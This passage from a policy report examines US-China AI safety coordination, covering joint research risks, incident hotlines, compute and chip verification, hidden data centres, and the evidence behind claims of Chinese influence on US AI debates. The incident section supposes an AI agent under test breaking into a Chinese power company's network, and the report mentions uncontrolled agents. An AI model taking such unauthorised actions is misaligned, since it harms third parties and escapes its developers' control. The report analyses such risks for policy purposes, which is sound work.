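Some safety techniques also make a model more useful, so sharing them can help a rival build more capable AI. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers, for example, makes it less likely to produce dangerous text and better at following instructions. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, looked for the kinds of research where this problem is smallest. For each kind, they asked whether working with a rival would advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose other secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage.

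| Area of research | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Gives a chance to do damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

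Protocols are written procedures, such as a common format for incident reports. They carry little risk because they mostly record what both sides already know. Verification methods let one party confirm another's claim, for instance about how much computing power it used to train a model. This does not improve the model, but designing the method may require knowledge of the other side's chips. A rival could also hide a flaw in a jointly built tool and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

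Evaluations are riskier because testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers, and some developers now build that instruction into their products. A tester who shares a technique like this also shares a way to improve models. Shared infrastructure, such as a joint computing cluster, is riskiest because a rival could use it to build models as well as to study their safety.

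These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and the paper does not compare the benefits of each area. Protocols may score well partly because they contain little that is new. The ratings suggest that the exchange on testing that Bessent hoped for in November would be harder than work on protocols. The tests that matter most to national security, on hacking and biological weapons, draw on knowledge that neither government wants to give away. The two countries could still share the software that runs the tests while keeping the questions secret.

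Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to try out methods for checking compliance with a treaty. Much AI safety research is already open to both the United States and China. China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most of their papers have no foreign co-author.

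### What an incident notification would reveal

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, the agent breaks into a Chinese power company's network, and the US government decides to tell the Chinese government. The message has to help Chinese engineers remove the agent and convince Chinese officials that nobody ordered an attack.

| Part of the message | Why China needs it | What else China could learn | What the sender could leave out |
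|---|---|---|---|
| Time of the break-in and computers affected | To find and isolate them | How quickly the company noticed | When and how the company noticed |
| Internet addresses the agent used | To recognise and block its traffic | Where the company rents computers | Addresses that played no part |
| Who ran the agent, and whether it has stopped | To decide how to respond | That an American developer lost control | The developer's name, at first |
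| The software flaw it used | To close the hole | A way into other computers with the same flaw | The method, if a fix exists |
| The model's abilities | To judge what it might do next | How advanced an unreleased model is | Its design, training and test scores |

The software flaw is the most difficult item. Chinese engineers need to know about the flaw to fix it, but Chinese intelligence could use the same information to break into computers elsewhere. The American side could first tell the software's maker, then send Beijing the fix instead of the method of attack. That would protect other users, but the power company would stay exposed while the maker worked on the fix.

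Washington could not send the message without revealing that an American developer had an agent capable of breaking into a power company. But if Chinese engineers had found the intruder first, they might have learned this from their own records, and the message would have done the United States little harm.

Beijing would also want evidence that the break-in was an accident. The agent's record of its steps would be the best evidence, but it could reveal the test and the model's methods. An investigator whom both countries accepted could read the full record and report only whether it supported the American account. Without such an investigator, American officials would have to either send a message that China might not believe or reveal more than they wanted.

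Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* suggests that the channel could also cover rogue AI operating anywhere in the world. A warning about an agent in a third country would reveal nothing about the sender's companies, but it might show how much the sender's intelligence agencies can detect. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that how long the channel lasts would depend on how it protects sensitive information.

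### What counts as an incident

Bessent said in September that the two sides wanted to define a list of dangerous scenarios and agree on how to respond. The cases under discussion included uncontrolled agents, AI in the hands of non-state groups, and cyberattacks, according to *США предложили Китаю экстренно сообщать об опасных инцидентах с ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian technology press. Even with such a list, the governments would still need to decide how serious an event must be before one calls the other.

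Triolo thought one likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. A break-in like the one at Australia's Medicare portal would fit Triolo's description if it happened in China, but probably not Chan's, because the agent did no known serious damage.

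With a low threshold, officials could receive dozens of minor reports and may pay less attention to a serious one. But a threshold based on harm can delay the warning until the harm has happened. A compromise would be to report any unauthorised access to government systems or critical infrastructure, even if it did no damage, and to report other intrusions only if they caused serious damage.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Moscow-Washington hotline in 1963 because messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis the year before. The direct teleprinter link was for use "in time of emergency", and the governments let the leaders decide what counted as an emergency instead of writing a detailed list. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to help a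 damaged American ship, not to join the war. Advocates of an AI channel want it to do something similar.

The Tribune's objection that an AI incident is harder to define than a nuclear one therefore applies mainly to routine notices between technical staff. Those staff need written rules because they will handle events that are never reported to a president. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems. The two countries could have one line for leaders, with no precise threshold for using it, and a separate line for technical staff, with detailed rules.

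Both lines would depend on domestic reporting, and Triolo said the two countries would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents. No US federal law specifically requires this, according to *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an October 2026 commentary by Lee and Hedlin. Some states have reporting laws, but federal bills have stalled in Congress. The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but not to reporting them to a regulator.

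According to Lee and Hedlin, China has the opposite problem. Its government has broad power over technology companies and has recently required safety tests and protection against loss of control. But it divides this power among several agencies, some of which lack technical skill. Many of the best-qualified experts work at private institutes that cannot demand a company's records. Chinese officials might therefore have the authority to obtain a report but struggle to interpret it.

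A channel can also close when the two countries need it most. The United States and China agreed in 1998 to hold regular talks on preventing accidents at sea and in the air. The meetings stopped in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. An AI channel would be more useful if both governments promised to keep it open during disputes, though either could still break that promise.

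### Counting and locating chips

Limits on development require verification, a way for each party to check that the other is keeping the agreement. Suppose the United States and China banned any training run above a certain size. Researchers measure size by the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A large run needs thousands of specialised chips working for months, so most proposals for checking such a ban start with the chips.

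*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks. Inspectors would confirm that a developer made each model as it claims, that the model meets the agreed rules, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that no hidden data centres exist. A cheat would exploit the weakest check, so excellent inspections at known sites do not make up for poor detection of hidden ones.

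New chips are the easiest part to track because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a registered data centre. If a factory refused, the agreement could require it to stop production.

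This would be harder in China, which is trying to build its own chip industry. According to Udinmwen, Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best American chip they could buy under licence, and that he thought China was probably many years behind. As Chinese factories improve, the United States would depend more on inspectors inside China. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how either country would check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

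Inspectors would also need to confirm that a registered chip had stayed where it should be. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates live video tours of data centres as relatively established but fairly invasive. A newer method needs no visit. It measures how quickly a chip responds to a trusted server, which limits how far away the chip can be but doesn't show what it is doing. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip with a round-trip response time of two milliseconds is at most about 200 kilometres from the server.

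### Checking what the chips do

At a registered data centre, the developer would declare which models it trained, on what data and with what code. Inspectors could repeat a small part of the work on computers they trusted and check whether the results matched. They could also compare the declared work with the electricity used. If a developer declared a 30-day training run but its chips had drawn full power for 90 days, it would have to explain the other 60 days.

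The model, data and code are valuable secrets, so inspectors could not ask to see everything. Baker and colleagues consider devices that would monitor the chips and confidentially analyse what they record. Some would sit on the cables between chips, some would measure power use, and others would be built into the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a simpler arrangement, in which one device on the connection between the data centre and the outside world would record the traffic for later checks. So far this is only a schematic design.

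An agreement could also restrict what chips can do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would allow inspectors to limit the speed of the links between chips. The chips could still run existing models for users but could not easily be used together to train a new one. The draft cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already uses round-the-clock surveillance to supplement its nuclear inspections.

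| Method | What it can show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Hidden or misdeclared work | Usable soon, but of uncertain effectiveness |
| Visits by inspectors | Hardware present at known sites | Usable now, but not continuous |
| Live video tours | Whether chips are where the owner says | Relatively established |
| Satellite images | Large data centres | Usable now, for sites above about 10 megawatts |
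| Timing of chips' replies | Rough location | New |
| Power meters and taps on cables | Whether declared work matches actual work | Needs research and testing |
| Security features inside chips | Detailed records of chips' activity | Some versions common, but not yet secure enough to rely on |

The rating for visits comes from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). It adds that the most demanding kind of audit, which combines surprise visits with continuous monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified. But they expect that a determined state could evade the monitoring devices until researchers make substantial progress on them.

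The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows what inspectors can do with the right equipment and access. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors counted the missiles, watched the other side destroy them and made short-notice visits. American inspectors also monitored the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Votkinsk factory still made a permitted missile that partly resembled a banned one, so the Americans were allowed to measure large cargo as it left and X-ray some of it. They did not need to see the production line. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

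The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had planned. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. The inspections had worked at the sites listed in the treaty, but they could not settle a dispute about a new missile that arose after they ended. An AI agreement would need inspections for as long as its limits lasted, and a way to investigate undeclared sites.

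### Finding a hidden data centre

Most of the world's AI chips are in buildings that outside researchers have not identified. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch had traced 15.7 million to a company but matched only 15 per cent to particular buildings, in a project that looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even after further tracing, about a million chips would remain unaccounted for, enough for ten secret clusters of 100,000 chips each.

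They measure facilities in H100-equivalents, a unit based on an Nvidia AI chip. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks odd on such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. In the one study they rely on, a computer program found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one.

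Electricity records are of limited help in finding a hidden data center, because a 10-megawatt site uses power steadily day and night, as do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Inspectors would also need to get the records from the local power company, and a cheating government could withhold or falsify them. If the government disguised the building, Koopmanschap and Barten think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape detection, though 100,000 would be hard to hide.

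How much this matters depends on the size of training run the agreement bans. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that set a ceiling, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If a hidden cluster managed 40 per cent of that, it would reach the ceilings in roughly these times:

| Hidden chips | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^27 operations |
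|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

A government with 10,000 hidden chips could break the strictest proposed ceiling on training runs in three days but would need eight years to break the loosest. Inspectors have a fair chance of enforcing a limit on the largest runs, because a cheat would need a site that is hard to hide, but little chance of enforcing a low limit against a government with a few thousand undeclared chips. The draft treaty with the strictest ceiling would also monitor clusters of as few as 16 H100s, which no satellite could find.

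Enforcement also gets harder over time, because the ceiling has to fall as training methods become more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) says rogue data centres are hard to detect and recommends tracking chips instead. It also warns that highly capable AI might help a cheat defeat the checks.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, shows how badly an agreement can fail without inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin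 admitted to it in 1992.

This history is a reason to be cautious about relying on whistleblowers, the verification method that Baker and colleagues consider closest to ready. Thousands of Soviet employees knew something about the weapons programme, yet no senior scientist exposed it to the West for 14 years after the treaty took effect. Chinese employees who wanted to report a secret training run would also take a great personal risk. Frontier AI may be easier to detect than germs because it needs so many chips, but this advantage shrinks as the ceiling on training compute falls.

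But checks do not have to be perfect to deter cheating. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each state gets 5 if both hold back and 2.5 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 6.6. If a state caught cheating loses its advantage because the other starts racing too, cheating has a lower expected payoff than keeping the promise when the chance of getting caught in time is above 39 per cent. These payoffs are invented, and it would take a much higher chance of being caught to deter a state that expected to gain a permanent advantage before anyone noticed.

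### Promises about behaviour

Some promises involve nothing an inspector could count. In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for its own firms. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying, and each country had to judge the other's compliance from the break-ins it discovered.

The American security company FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by suspected Chinese groups had fallen sharply, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, before the pledge. The decline followed a reorganisation of the Chinese military's work and American criminal charges against Chinese officers, either of which may have contributed. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the pledge, which China denied. The pledge may have reduced commercial hacking for a time, but nobody could separate its effect from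 those of the reorganisation and the charges.

The understanding Bessent described in November, that people must take part in military decisions made with AI, would be even harder to check. An inspector who saw an officer approve a strike could not tell whether the officer had thought about it or simply accepted the machine's advice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations without clear limits on which decisions people must make. Both governments could therefore break the promise without intending to.

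### How much trust each form requires

A country needs more trust in its rival when it would lose more from the rival's cheating and would be less likely to notice in time. The forms of coordination below are ranked by how much trust they need, from least to most.

| Rank | Form of coordination | What happens if the other side cheats | What reduces the need for trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Joint work on protocols and verification methods | It contributes little or hides a flaw in a shared tool | Public development and outside review |
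| 2 | Sharing testing methods | It takes more than it gives, or uses the tests to improve its models | Keeping the most sensitive tests secret |
| 3 | Incident notification | It stays silent, or disguises an attack as an accident | Technical evidence and an accepted investigator |
| 4 | Accepting the other side's test results | It approves a dangerous model | Repeating some of the tests |
| 5 | A ceiling on the largest training runs | It gains months of secret progress | Chip tracking, inspections and satellites |
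| 6 | A low ceiling on training, or a promise about military use | It gains an advantage that may never come to light | Very little at present |

The order of the last two could change. If engineers build monitoring devices that both countries accept, a ceiling on the largest training runs would require much less trust than it does now. If developers instead learn to train dangerous models on a few thousand chips, a useful ceiling would have to be so low that the two governments would again have to rely on each other's word.

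## How much foreign direction has been shown?

Some Americans will not consider the terms of an agreement with China until they know whether the people recommending it speak for themselves. The Bitcoin Policy Institute and the lawmakers who relied on its report suspect that many of those people do not. They make claims about covert activity, foreign money and an effect on American opinion, and the evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others. By December 2026, two companies had found covert accounts, probably run from China, that posted about data centres. As of that date, no public evidence showed that a foreign government was directing the Americans who campaign for AI safety or for talks with Beijing.

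### Fake Americans on electricity bills

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned because they probably belonged to covert Chinese operations. The operators of the first group wrote in simplified Chinese and hid their location with software, since OpenAI does not allow access from China. OpenAI thinks they were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments.

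The team posed as Americans from a variety of backgrounds and posted comments and images on X that blamed AI data centres for rising household electricity bills. It included links to real news stories. In one case it asked ChatGPT for comic strips, based on a regional newspaper's genuine reporting, about a grid operator's capacity auctions, in which power companies bid to guarantee future supply. The team also tried to harass Chinese dissidents, and it invented Chinese immigrants in America, including students and mothers, to encourage a former Chinese police officer to criticise the United States on YouTube.

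The second group produced cartoons and comments against President Trump's tariffs, with instructions to show Trump and leave out Xi Jinping. Its language suggested a link to China's police, but OpenAI could not establish which institution it belonged to. In some of its material, the group accused the United States of seeking technological dominance and the power to make the rules, and named AI as one of the contested technologies. Neither group came closer than this to discussing international AI governance.

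OpenAI put the activity in the lowest category of a scale that measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts, and most of the posts drew little or no response. Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, told reporters that "the debate existed already," according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate*. The company said it had not previously seen a China-linked operation use its models to join the argument over data centres.

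Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reported X's announcement on 27 August that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which about 200, or one in a thousand, had posted about American AI and energy policy. Those posts concerned electricity prices, strain on the grid and data-centre companies profiting at the public's expense. DiResta observes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that politicians were nonetheless soon speaking of 200,000 accounts manufacturing opposition to data centres.

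Renée DiResta analysed networks like this one at Stanford for years, often with data from the platforms. She complains that X did not say how many people the 200 accounts had reached, what the other 199,800 were doing, or whether the 200 formed a campaign of their own. Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher who reconstructed some of the activity, found that the network had essentially no audience. X and OpenAI may also have found the same people, since at least two of the images that X released had already appeared in OpenAI's report, according to TechSpot (2026).

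Such operations normally lack an audience. DiResta describes six Chinese and Iranian networks that Twitter removed before the 2022 midterm elections. Of their 705,864 tweets, 84 per cent received no likes. She has a reason to stress this, because she wants platforms to resume sharing data with outside researchers, but her figures come from data that Twitter released.

People who take the Chinese activity more seriously focus on what it reveals about intentions. FDD's *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), a brief from a Washington national security institute, cites a 2022 precedent in which covert Chinese accounts posed as Texans to stir up opposition to rare-earth processing plants. China dominates the rare-earth market, so the motive was easy to see. If Chinese operators attack one strategic industry after another, it makes sense to expose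 them before they find an audience. But the brief describes the operation as "Beijing" testing its messages. OpenAI attributed the testing to "PRC-origin influence operators", whose likely clients were provincial governments, and its report does not trace any order to the national leadership.

Industry groups have made stronger claims on less evidence. In Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim*, they list posts against data centres from accounts in South Asia, Africa and Poland, but admit that they cannot say precisely how many such posts come from China and its proxies. One of their examples is a Facebook page called "Indiana Life", which has 44,000 followers. It operates from Bangladesh, which shows that a foreigner runs it but not that China directs it. A page like that may simply be trying to earn advertising money.

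OpenAI and X, the two companies that reported covert accounts, would both benefit if the public came to regard opposition to data centres as Chinese propaganda. OpenAI needs data centres and is backing a $500 billion one in Ohio, according to Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*. X belongs to Elon Musk, whose AI businesses also depend on data centres. OpenAI's report is more credible because it describes the evidence in detail and says the campaign failed, which does not help the company's case for building. X published too little for anyone to check its claim properly.

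Neither company reported covert posts about an incident hotline, joint testing or an AI treaty. The lawmakers cite none in their letters, and no comparable finding about AI safety diplomacy appears to be public. An operation aimed at a few officials or scientists might leave no trace on social media, so the absence of such reports does not rule one out. But the posts about electricity bills are not evidence that such an operation exists.

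### What the foreign money paid for

In *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, the blogger Andy Masley traces two large sums cited in this debate, $39 million and $2 billion, to their origins. Masley thinks the country should build data centres, so his doubts about the foreign-influence story go against his own side of the argument.

The smaller sum comes from an April 2026 report by the American Energy Institute, which found that 12 organisations opposed to data centres had received more than $39 million from Swiss, British and Danish donors. The report did not claim that China was involved. Most of the gifts were spread over ten years or more, a period mostly before the data-centre boom, and supported climate and progressive groups in general. An equal split over ten years would give each group about $325,000 a year for all its work.

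The $2 billion figure in the Bitcoin Policy Institute's report comes from a study by Americans for Public Trust, which later raised its total to more than $2.65 billion. The figure covers gifts from six sources, mostly over about a decade, to hundreds of American organisations working on conservation, health and other subjects. Nobody has shown how much of the money paid for campaigns against data centres.

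Hansjörg Wyss, the best-known of the donors, is a Swiss citizen who has lived in Wyoming for decades. One of his funds generally does not have to disclose its contributors, and people who want more openness about political money can reasonably object to that. The supposed link to Beijing through the Oak Foundation is much weaker. Masley found a $1 million grant from the foundation in 2018 to make China's overseas construction less polluting. The foundation's environmental programme gave out $65 million the following year.

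The money from Neville Roy Singham deserves more suspicion, given his ties to China. But Fox News's count ends in 2023, two years before the December 2025 letter calling for a national moratorium. Masley found a credible tie to Singham's network for two of the letter's more than 230 signatories. He accepts that CodePink and the Party for Socialism and Liberation have turned their attention to data centres, and that in one or two places they helped large numbers of angry residents stop a project. He suspects the two groups would have opposed data centres anyway, which is plausible for far-left organisations but hard to prove.

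A gift can help a group spread its message without determining what that message is. To show direction, investigators would need something like a grant agreement that required work on data centres, a message with instructions, or a sudden change of position after a payment. The published totals include no evidence of this kind.

The campaigners' demands are also evidence. Masley points out that Sanders's moratorium bill would ban exports of advanced computing hardware to countries without equivalent AI safeguards, including China. Chips are what Chinese developers most need from the United States. If Beijing had designed the bill, or if its sponsor had taken Beijing's advice, it would hardly cut off that supply.

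### Whether it changed American opinion

Polls on data centres ask different questions and get different answers, but the two that repeated their question both found opposition growing.

| Poll | Date | People asked about a data centre in their area | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | August 2025 and May 2026 | Evenly split, then 21% for and 71% against | Masley |
| Gallup | May 2026 | 71% against | Axios |
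| Harvard/MIT | Reported in June 2026 | 40% for, 32% against | Axios |
| Ipsos | Reported in June 2026 | 57% against | Broadband Breakfast |
| University of Pennsylvania | February–March and August 2026 | 49% against, then 61% | Axios |

If the Pennsylvania survey is right, about 30 million adults moved into opposition in roughly five months. Two hundred accounts that almost nobody read cannot explain a change of that size. Electricity prices are a more likely cause. In the Ipsos poll, 77 per cent of respondents were concerned that data centres would raise them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sen. Cotton Alleges Chinese Influence Behind U.S. Data Center Backlash* (2026).

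Experts who spoke to the press were sceptical too. Experts cited in Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* found it far-fetched that China was meaningfully driving the opposition, and said Chinese state media was taking advantage of opposition that already existed. Ben Green of the University of Michigan told Fortune in June that anyone who doubted the anger was real should go to a town hall meeting. He added that if China could change American opinion this much, it would probably use the power on something more important than data centres, according to the Ford School's *Green* (2026). His second point is a good reply to the claim that China created the opposition, but it does not exclude a small contribution.

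A small contribution could matter in a town where the council is divided and a few dozen organised people can fill a meeting. To measure its effect, researchers would have to compare similar towns with and without a Singham-funded group, or ask residents where they first heard about the project. Nobody seems to have done either, so the claim that foreign activity changed policy rests on the activity and the opposition happening in the same years.

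### What FARA asks, and what it leaves alone

The lawmakers want the Justice Department to decide whether anyone broke FARA, the law on registering as a foreign agent. *FARA's Future*, an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale published on Mondaq, quotes the statute's description of an agent as somebody who acts "at the order, request, or under the direction or control" of a foreign principal.

Someone does not meet this definition just by agreeing with Beijing, repeating its arguments or writing for its newspapers. If agreement were enough, every American who thinks chip controls are a mistake would have to register, including executives of American chip companies.

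However, a request can be enough, even without a contract or payment. In 1982 a federal appeals court considered what "request" means in a case about an American committee that raised money for Irish republicans. The court placed a request somewhere between a command and a plea, and thought it important whether the foreign principal had singled out particular people to act. So if a Chinese official asked an American campaigner to organise a petition against data centres and she did, she might have to register as a foreign agent, even if she fully agreed with the petition. A China Daily article urging all Americans to protest would not make its readers foreign agents.

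FARA covers activity within the United States. Xue Lan and Zeng Yi joined the Sanders panel by video from China, so they would probably not have had to register even if their government had asked them to appear. For the same reason, the law is of little use against the people behind the fake accounts, whose work is the clearest case of interference in this debate. FDD recommends sanctions on contractors who run such accounts and on the officials who hire them.

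FARA counts a person outside the United States as a foreign principal, unless he is an American citizen whose permanent home is in the United States. Prosecutors might therefore argue that Singham, an American living in Shanghai, is himself a foreign principal, and that a group which campaigned at his request should have registered. They could win such a case without showing that he took instructions from Beijing. Critics would then have proof that a rich man in China had secretly directed the group, but not that the Chinese government had.

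A second law, Section 951, makes it a crime to act in the United States as an agent of a foreign government without notifying the attorney general. Eileen Wang, the mayor of Arcadia, California, pleaded guilty under it in May 2026. According to Mondaq, she admitted that before her election she had worked at the direction of Chinese officials on a website presented as local news for Chinese Americans. The site carried material the officials told her to publish, including denials of abuses against Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

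The prosecution of Sue Mi Terry, a former CIA analyst, is closer to the work of policy panels. Prosecutors alleged that she took direction from South Korean intelligence officers while she worked at think tanks. They said that an officer photographed her notes of an off-the-record meeting with the secretary of state, and that the South Koreans gave her designer handbags and put about $37,000 into an account at her employer. Caplin & Drysdale's *DOJ Defers Prosecution In Sue Mi Terry Case* (2026) reports that two weeks before jury selection, prosecutors agreed to suspend the case for a year and then drop it if she meets certain conditions. She did not admit guilt, but she accepted a statement of facts that restates many of the allegations in milder terms.

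In both cases prosecutors could name the foreign officials' requests and say what the accused did in response. Nobody has published anything like that about the Sanders panel, or about the Centre for the Governance of AI, the British group that Senator Cruz thought should have registered.

### Investigations without a public result

The government had cut back its own ability to find such evidence before the lawmakers asked for it. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, where a number of criminal cases had begun, and told prosecutors to bring criminal FARA charges only for conduct similar to traditional espionage. That September President Trump ordered terrorism task forces to pursue FARA charges in some cases linked to political violence, according to Mondaq's *FARA Enforcement In 2025* (2026).

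On 16 September 2026 the Justice Department publicly reminded people that unregistered foreign agents can go to prison. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”*, connects this warning to AI because two days earlier Trump had written that "Traitors" were conspiring against AI and data centres and that only China was happy about it. The timing is suggestive, but the connection is Klippenstein's inference. He also describes the notice as covering anyone whose public activity furthers a foreign power's goals. As quoted and summarised in The Ritz Herald's *Justice Department Warns of Prison Risk for Unregistered Foreign Agents*, the notice applies to people who do this as a foreign power's agents, and promises to protect free expression. A warning that mentions demonstrations could still frighten a protester, particularly after the president's posts.

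The most advanced investigation concerns Singham. *Husband of Code Pink founder being investigated under federal agent and tax laws* (CBS News, 2026) cites sources who said that a federal grand jury in New York was examining him by July 2026 and that the inquiry began with possible FARA violations. A grand jury hears the prosecutors' evidence and decides whether to bring charges, so its existence does not mean that he did anything wrong. The press had reported no charge against him by December.

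Senator Cotton complained in June that nobody in the network he described had faced a FARA charge. Six months later there was still no sign of one, and no agency appears to have published a finding in response to his letter or the House letters. The Justice Department's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that FARA investigations are confidential and that the responsible unit cannot give updates even to people who send in tips. The lack of a public result therefore doesn't clear anyone, but lawmakers have no basis for talking as though an investigation had already confirmed the allegations.

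### The nuclear freeze

American politicians made a very similar charge in 1982 against the nuclear freeze movement, which wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to simultaneously and verifiably stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Perhaps a million people marched in New York that June, and in the autumn voters approved the idea in most of the states that put it on the ballot. The movement is a closer parallel to AI safety coordination than the fight over data centres, because its central demand was an agreement with America's rival.

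President Ronald Reagan opposed the freeze, which he believed would lock in a Soviet advantage. On 4 October 1982 he told veterans in Columbus, Ohio, that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating the sincere people in the movement. At a news conference on 11 November he said there was no question that foreign agents had helped instigate the movement and keep it going. When reporters asked for evidence, the White House referred them to State Department reports and magazine articles, including one in Reader's Digest.

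The House Intelligence Committee had questioned the CIA and the FBI about Soviet propaganda that July, and it published the testimony in December. Its chairman, the Massachusetts Democrat Edward Boland, said the hearings had produced no evidence that the Soviets directed, managed or manipulated the freeze movement. In a report released in March 1983, the FBI also said it did not believe that the Soviets controlled the movement or had gained a dominant role in it.

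The Soviet Union did try to direct the peace movement in the West. It paid for the World Peace Council, an international organisation that reliably took Moscow's side, and the council's American affiliate worked in the movement alongside the Communist Party USA. The FBI thought both were trying to steer the movement towards Soviet positions. Soviet intelligence officers also sought out American activists. Denmark expelled a Soviet diplomat in 1981 and accused the KGB of offering to pay for newspaper advertisements supporting a Nordic nuclear-free zone.

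Reagan was right that Moscow welcomed the freeze and worked to encourage it, but the investigators did not support his claim that its agents kept the movement going. The same may turn out to be true of China and data centres, though the public has less evidence to judge by. In 1983 it had the conclusions of the FBI and a congressional committee with access to secret evidence, whereas in 2026 it has reports from two technology companies, an advocacy group and some bloggers.

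Reagan's suspicion of the movement did not stop him from signing the INF Treaty with Moscow in 1987.

### A test for participation and interference

It is useful to judge any foreign involvement by what somebody hid. A speaker who gives his real name and employer, and whose government posts are on record, is taking part openly. If a foreign government secretly asked for the speech, paid for it or wrote it, the speaker has deceived his listeners, even if he agrees with all of it. Threats against a speaker or his family are also interference, even when they are made openly.

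The result does not depend on whether the message is true or persuaded anyone. If a foreign tie is known but its role is unclear, foreign direction remains unproven, and both critics and defenders should say so.

| Case | What the audience could know | What somebody hid | Result on the public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and Zeng on the Sanders panel | Their names and state posts, though Sanders left one out | Nothing that anyone has shown | Open participation |
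| CGTN and China Daily on data centres | The publisher | Nothing that anyone has shown | Open influence |
| European gifts to climate groups | Most donors and sums | The contributors to one Wyss fund | No foreign direction shown |
| Singham's groups | Their names and opinions | Some ties to one another, and perhaps who directs them | Unproven |
| The accounts that OpenAI banned | Only an invented American identity | Who the operators were and where they worked | Interference, with little reach |
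| Eileen Wang's website | That it claimed to be local news | Instructions from Chinese officials | Interference, admitted in court |

Organisers of meetings between Chinese and American experts can make this test easy to apply by listing each speaker's government posts in the programme and saying who paid for the event and who suggested the guests.

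## How race language affects opinion and policy

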